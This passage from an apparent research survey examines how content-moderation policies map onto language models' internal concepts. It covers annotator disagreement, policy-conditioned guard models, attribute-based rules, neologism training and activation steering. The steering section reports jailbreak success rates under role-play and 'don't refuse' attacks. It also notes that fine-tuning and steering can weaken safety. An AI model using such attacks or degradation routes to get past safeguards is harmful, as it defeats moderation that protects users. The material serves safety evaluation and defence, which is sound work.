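In both rows, the rater fraction rises steadily with the score. But in the second row, annotators are evenly split at a score of 2, which the probe classifies as clearly hateful. Regressing disagreement on distance from 0 therefore gives a slope of −0.21 for the first row and only −0.07 for the second. Researchers should also plot disagreement against the score itself. A peak away from the threshold would mean the model ranks posts as people do but its threshold differs from theirs, as may have happened with the commercial model.

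If the probe separates clear cases well but there is no peak anywhere, the researchers could train a second probe to predict disagreement directly. If the second probe worked on new posts, that would mean the model represents what people argue about separately from how hateful a post is. If it also failed, the disagreement might depend on things that aren't in the text, such as annotators' mistakes or personal experiences.

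Differences in annotators' values could also produce a null result when the model matches the majority's category perfectly. If 30% of annotators firmly count reclaimed slurs as hateful and the rest exempt them, the labels on those posts have an entropy of 0.88 bits, but a model with the majority's category would not necessarily place the posts near its boundary. To check for this, researchers could group annotators by how they label such posts and fit a separate probe for each group. If each probe worked well on new posts, the model would carry enough information for both categories, and the original test would have failed only because it treated them as one.

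Röttger and colleagues' 200 tweets would be a small but useful starting point, because one group of annotators labelled them according to their own views and another followed detailed guidelines. The same activations could therefore be compared with each group's disagreements. If distance from the probe's boundary predicted disagreement in the first group but not in the second, the model would appear to have the ordinary concept of hate speech, with a different boundary from the written rule's. But the second group agreed much more, which leaves fewer contested tweets to predict, so a null result there would be weak evidence without a larger set.

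## Ways to connect a policy boundary to what a model represents

If a company's rule on hate speech has a different boundary from the model's concept, the company can still try to make the model apply the rule. It can put the rule in the prompt, build the category out of simpler attributes, teach the model a new word, or work directly on the model's activations.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | Where it tends to fail |
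|---|---|---|---|
| Policy as text | The written policy and the item | A verdict, sometimes with the rule that was broken | Policies unlike those used in training |
| Attributes and rules | A list of attributes and a rule that combines them | A verdict that people can trace back to the attributes | Wrong or disputed attributes |
| New word | Examples of a concept | A word that people can use in prompts | Concepts that the examples define badly |
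| Internal direction | Contrasting examples and access to activations | A score, or a change in behaviour | Weak control, and effects on other kinds of harm |

### Giving a guard model the policy as text

Most guard models learn one taxonomy in training and use it to classify all content. A policy-conditioned guard model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, takes the policy as part of its input, so a company can change a rule without retraining the model.

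A model that makes little use of the policy it is given, and flags whatever it already classifies as harmful, will still score well because most policies label most content the same way. In AEGIS2.0, for example, giving the guard model the full rules instead of the category names left its average score almost unchanged. A better test of whether a model uses the policy is to keep the item the same and change the rule so that the correct label flips.

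*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind, built from 265 images and 28 policies. For example, its social media policy on nudity allows a photo of someone in a bikini, but its family-safe one does not. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each area of risk, and an image counts as unsafe if it breaks any of them.

Their flip score uses pairs of prompts that have the same image but opposite correct labels. A pair counts only if the model gets both labels right, so a model that ignores the policy scores 0. F1 can miss this failure because half the test items are unsafe, so a model that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67 out of 100. The guard model GuardReasoner-VL-3B had an average F1 of 59 but an average flip score of only 3.

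"Familiar" policies in the next table are those that PolicyShiftGuard saw in training. The other models hadn't trained on either set.

| Model | F1, familiar | F1, unseen | Flip score, familiar | Flip score, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 61.5 | 54.2 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
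| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 47.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| People | 89.1 | 91.1 | – | – |

PolicyShiftGuard-7B's F1 is about 20 points lower on unseen policies. These policies don't seem inherently harder, since people and Gemini did better on them. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the researchers trained to make PolicyShiftGuard-7B, also did worse on them, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap.

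The flip score fell much less, probably because of how the researchers trained the model. In the first stage, they shuffled the order and names of the policies so that the model couldn't learn, for example, that the second rule always concerns violence. In the second stage, they used pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that blocks it and one with a policy that allows it. Part of the training penalty was

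$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - [s(\text{blocking}) - s(\text{allowing})]\big)$$

where s is the model's score for "unsafe" under each policy and m is the required margin. With a margin of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.8, the penalty is 0.8. It disappears only when the blocking policy produces a score at least 1 higher.

After the first stage, the 7B model's flip score was 83 on familiar policies and 58 on unseen ones. After the second, the scores were 74 and 70. Average F1 rose from 73 to 77 in the second stage, but fell to 59 when the researchers trained on the same pairs without the penalty. Showing the model more policies therefore helped only when the training also rewarded it for responding to the difference between them.

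*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how poor the results of training on a single policy can be. The study used 62 pairs of images, each an unsafe image and an edited version without the offending detail. People labelled every image under five policies, from L1, which allows everything, to L5, which forbids even a kiss. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores after ordinary training on one policy, measured by accuracy for L1 and F1 for the rest.

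| Trained on | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
| L5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |

The dramatic result in the second row is less informative than the last two rows because every label under L1 is "safe", so the model only had to learn to give that answer. The last two rows show that training on L4 improved the L4 score by 3 points and reduced the L5 score by 12.

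Piao and colleagues suggest that models do worst under counterintuitive policies because these policies conflict with the models' own concept of safety. The scores don't show this clearly, because F1 depends on the share of images that are unsafe. Under L5, 59% of the images are unsafe, so flagging every image would give an F1 of 74, higher than the untrained model's 70. Their best training method on this benchmark raised the average over the five policies only from 48.7 to 49.4. With so few images, that gain is too small to mean much.

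*SingGuard* (2026), from the financial technology company Ant Group, covers both text and images. It describes training data in which editing a rule changes the correct label. For example, adding an exemption can change an item's label from unsafe to safe. In tests that pair each item with both matching and non-matching policies, the model was 74% accurate, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

High scores on several taxonomies are weak evidence that a guard model adapts to the policy in its prompt. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model from the games company Roblox, trained on over 384,000 examples that keep the category definitions of their original datasets. On a test based on Roblox's own taxonomy, it had an F1 of 79.6, compared with 66.3 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Llama Guard 3. But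 the researchers had generated much of the training data from Roblox's policy, and without that data the F1 was 20.3. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the full model scored 70.3 and Llama Guard 3 scored 79.4. The researchers compared results across datasets but never changed the rule for the same item, so a high score could come from having learned several taxonomies instead of from following the one in the prompt.

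### Building the category from attributes

A company can also set the boundary with an explicit rule and use models only to detect the concepts in that rule. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this, Policy Projector, which has three levels. Cases are examples of what users ask and how a model responds. Concepts, such as "medical advice", group similar cases under a short written definition. Policy rules state what should happen when certain concepts are present. Under one rule in the study, if a text contains violence and graphic details, its summary should leave out the graphic details.

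Song and colleagues used the same idea to label their images. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows real gore or comes from a news report, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied each policy to these facts. The social media policy, for example, blocks real gore unless the image is a news or historical record or shows a combat sport.

Consider a rule against violence and graphic detail, but not news reporting. In logical form, it blocks a text if

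$$\text{violence AND graphic detail AND NOT news}$$

Suppose writers then complain that the rule bans horror stories, and the company exempts fiction. The last condition becomes NOT (news OR fiction).

| Text | Violence | Graphic detail | News | Fiction | First rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper describes the wounds of people hurt in a bombing | yes | yes | yes | no | allow | allow |
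| A horror story describes a stabbing in gory detail | yes | yes | no | yes | block | allow |
| An eyewitness posts a gory description of a street attack | yes | yes | no | no | block | block |

Only the horror story changes, and the reason is clear. The company has to check its texts for one new attribute, but the other labels remain valid. This approach suits revisions such as Meta's in January 2025, which mostly changed the exceptions.

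However, annotators still disagree about which attributes a post has. Some would say that an eyewitness who posts about an attack is reporting news, and the rule can't settle whether they are right.

Errors also become more likely as a rule uses more attributes. Lam and colleagues report that their tool matched cases to concepts correctly 85.8% of the time. If each attribute in the example were that accurate and errors were independent, all three attributes would be right, and the first rule would block the eyewitness post, 63% of the time. The rule would wrongly block the newspaper article about 10% of the time. Adding the fourth attribute would lower the chance of blocking the eyewitness post to 54%, because each new exemption adds another way to miss a text that should be blocked.

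The written and executable versions of a rule can also differ. In Song and colleagues' strictest policy on drugs and alcohol, the description allows substances in educational settings. The executable rule applies that exemption only to medicines, so it would block a photo of a wine bottle in a chemistry lesson. A model that followed the description could reasonably allow the photo, which would be wrong under the executable rule.

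The example also shows how a probe might seem to find a policy category that the model doesn't have. We can score each text as violence + graphic detail − news, counting each attribute as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The eyewitness post scores 2, while the newspaper article and a post that only mentions a fight each score 1, so a threshold of 1.5 reproduces the first rule exactly. If the model has a readable direction for each attribute, a linear probe trained on the rule's labels can combine them in the same way. The probe's weights would then look like a "prohibited violence" direction, although the model might represent only the three attributes.

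### Teaching the model a new word

Some of the researchers who proposed coining new words for machine concepts followed their position paper with an experimental study. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. A language model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. The researchers trained only the embeddings of the new words and left the rest of the model unchanged.

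To train a new word for flattering answers, the researchers added "Give me a ___ answer" to ordinary questions, with the new word in the blank. They then adjusted the word's embedding to make flattering answers more likely and the model's usual answers less likely. Each of seven simple concepts had 2,100 training examples.

They measured success by how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples the word closed:

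$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of training examples} - \text{usual score}}$$

For instance, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples for a "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. The word closed 98% of that gap, so answers averaged about two sentences.

The researchers also asked Gemma what each word meant. To check each answer, they replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's description of it and measured the effect again.

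| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions mostly worked, but a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote them from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, and it may have drawn on Gemma's writing style as well as the content of those answers. A description can also score well without capturing the concept. For example, the description for wrong answers included things like random strings of characters and refusals to engage. Following it would produce wrong answers, but it doesn't describe what "wrong" means.

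Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word meaning a single-sentence answer, and asking it for "a lack answer" shortened its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's replies. People wouldn't recognise this as a meaning of "lack", so a model's use of a familiar word is a poor guide to how it will respond to that word.

None of these concepts is a policy category. Most are styles of answer, and the rest of the study covers topics such as islands and payments. To test a policy, researchers could train a word on posts labelled under the Nvidia hate rule and ask the model whether new posts fit the word. If the model described the word as "angry or insulting", the word probably wouldn't capture the rule's exemptions. It could also encode the same shortcuts as a probe, because both are trained on the same kind of labelled examples.

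The new word may matter less for stronger models. Hewitt and colleagues also tried putting ten examples of a concept in the prompt. Gemma did far worse with these than with a trained word, but Gemini-2.5-Pro did quite well. A company with a strong model might get most of the benefit from a written definition and some borderline examples.

### Acting on directions for particular harms

The fourth approach uses the model's activations directly. *When Do Model Internals Help* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared three kinds of steering with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. All four methods used the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, on three open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

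Two of the steering methods add a single direction, one from a difference of means and the other from a linear probe. The third, flow steering, uses a small network to move each activation along a learned path. The table shows how often the models gave harmful help under two attacks, one based on role-play and the other on an instruction not to refuse. The last column shows how often they refused harmless requests.

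| Method | Role-play attack | Attack on refusals | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 29% | 21% |
| DPO | 3% | 2% | 28% |
| Difference of means | 41% | 29% | 22% |
| Probe direction | 41% | 29% | 20% |
| Flow steering | 31% | 20% | 28% |

Adding a single direction had almost no effect. The addition may have been too weak, since the researchers scaled each direction to length 1 and added it once. A separate sweep of up to four times that strength gave mixed results. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the difference of means at one layer raised harmful answers from 39% to 62%. Park and colleagues got clear effects from their category residuals, which they scaled relative to the length of the general harm direction.

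Flow steering was competitive with DPO when data was scarce. With 200 carefully filtered pairs, it reduced harmful answers in the smallest model to 27%, compared with 34% for DPO. With all 5,406 pairs, DPO reduced them to 0.3% and flow steering only to 26%.

Guan and colleagues also trained each method on one kind of harm (cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity) and tested it on the others. DPO generalized best, especially from a single kind of harm to harmful requests in general, though flow steering was best at generalizing from general training to particular harms. The single directions generalized little, and training them on one kind of harm sometimes made general safety worse.

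Training against toxicity that also reduces help with cybercrime is useful for general safety, but it is a problem for a policy that treats the two differently. A company that wanted to forbid insults but allow security research would need a method that affected only insults. The study doesn't measure whether training on one category increases refusals of harmless requests in another, so it can't show how precisely any method follows a category boundary. Its "toxicity" category also combines insults, manipulation and discrimination, so its results don't separate hate from harassment.

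Directions were more useful for detection. On answers from Qwen2.5-32B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.996 for the guard model Qwen3Guard. Another probe, with an AUROC of 0.971, needed about 760,000 times less extra computation than Qwen3Guard because it reused activations the model had already computed.

Such a probe can also compensate when further training makes a model less safe. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with DPO gave harmful help in 6% of attacks, but this rose to 50% after further training on harmless instructions. Blocking the answers the probe flagged reduced it to 4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. However, all these probes only separate safe from unsafe and don't distinguish between policy categories.

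### Does following a written rule require an internal category?

When a guard model gives the same image different labels under two policies, the label must depend partly on the policy in the prompt, so a fixed internal category can't fully explain it. The model may represent simpler attributes, such as gore and news reporting, and combine them as the policy requires. It may also form a representation of "this breaks the current rule" that exists only while that rule is in the prompt.

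A model can't apply a rule that forbids slurs but allows historical discussion unless it can recognise both. So a model plausibly needs internal concepts for the parts of a rule, but not for the category as a whole. The guard-model studies can't confirm this, because they measured the models' verdicts and not their activations.

One way to look for a temporary representation would be to train a probe on many policies to predict whether an item breaks the rule in the prompt, and then test it on new policies. The rule should come before the item, so that the item's activations can depend on it. Each policy should also block some items that another policy allows, and allow some that the other blocks. Otherwise the probe could succeed just by detecting strict policies.

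Steering could show whether the model combines attributes. Researchers would add a direction for news reporting to the model's activations for the eyewitness post. If it does combine attributes, the verdict should change from "block" to "allow" under the rule that exempts news, but stay the same under a rule with no such exemption. If the model relied on a fixed category of prohibited violence, the added direction should have much the same effect under both rules.

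Researchers could test whether a model depends on a stored concept of hate by removing its internal direction for hate, then asking it to apply a written hate speech policy and an invented rule of similar complexity about something unrelated. If only its performance on the hate speech policy got worse, the model would be using its own concept of hate to apply the policy. Researchers would also need to check posts covered by the policy's exemptions, where the ordinary concept and the written policy disagree, because a model could use its stored concept for clear cases and the policy's text only for exempted posts.

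If a model represents a policy's verdict only while the policy is in its prompt, a probe on an ordinary chat model can't read that verdict, because the prompt usually doesn't include the moderation policy. A company would have to probe for the attributes the policy uses and apply the rule outside the model, or run a separate guard model with the policy in its prompt.
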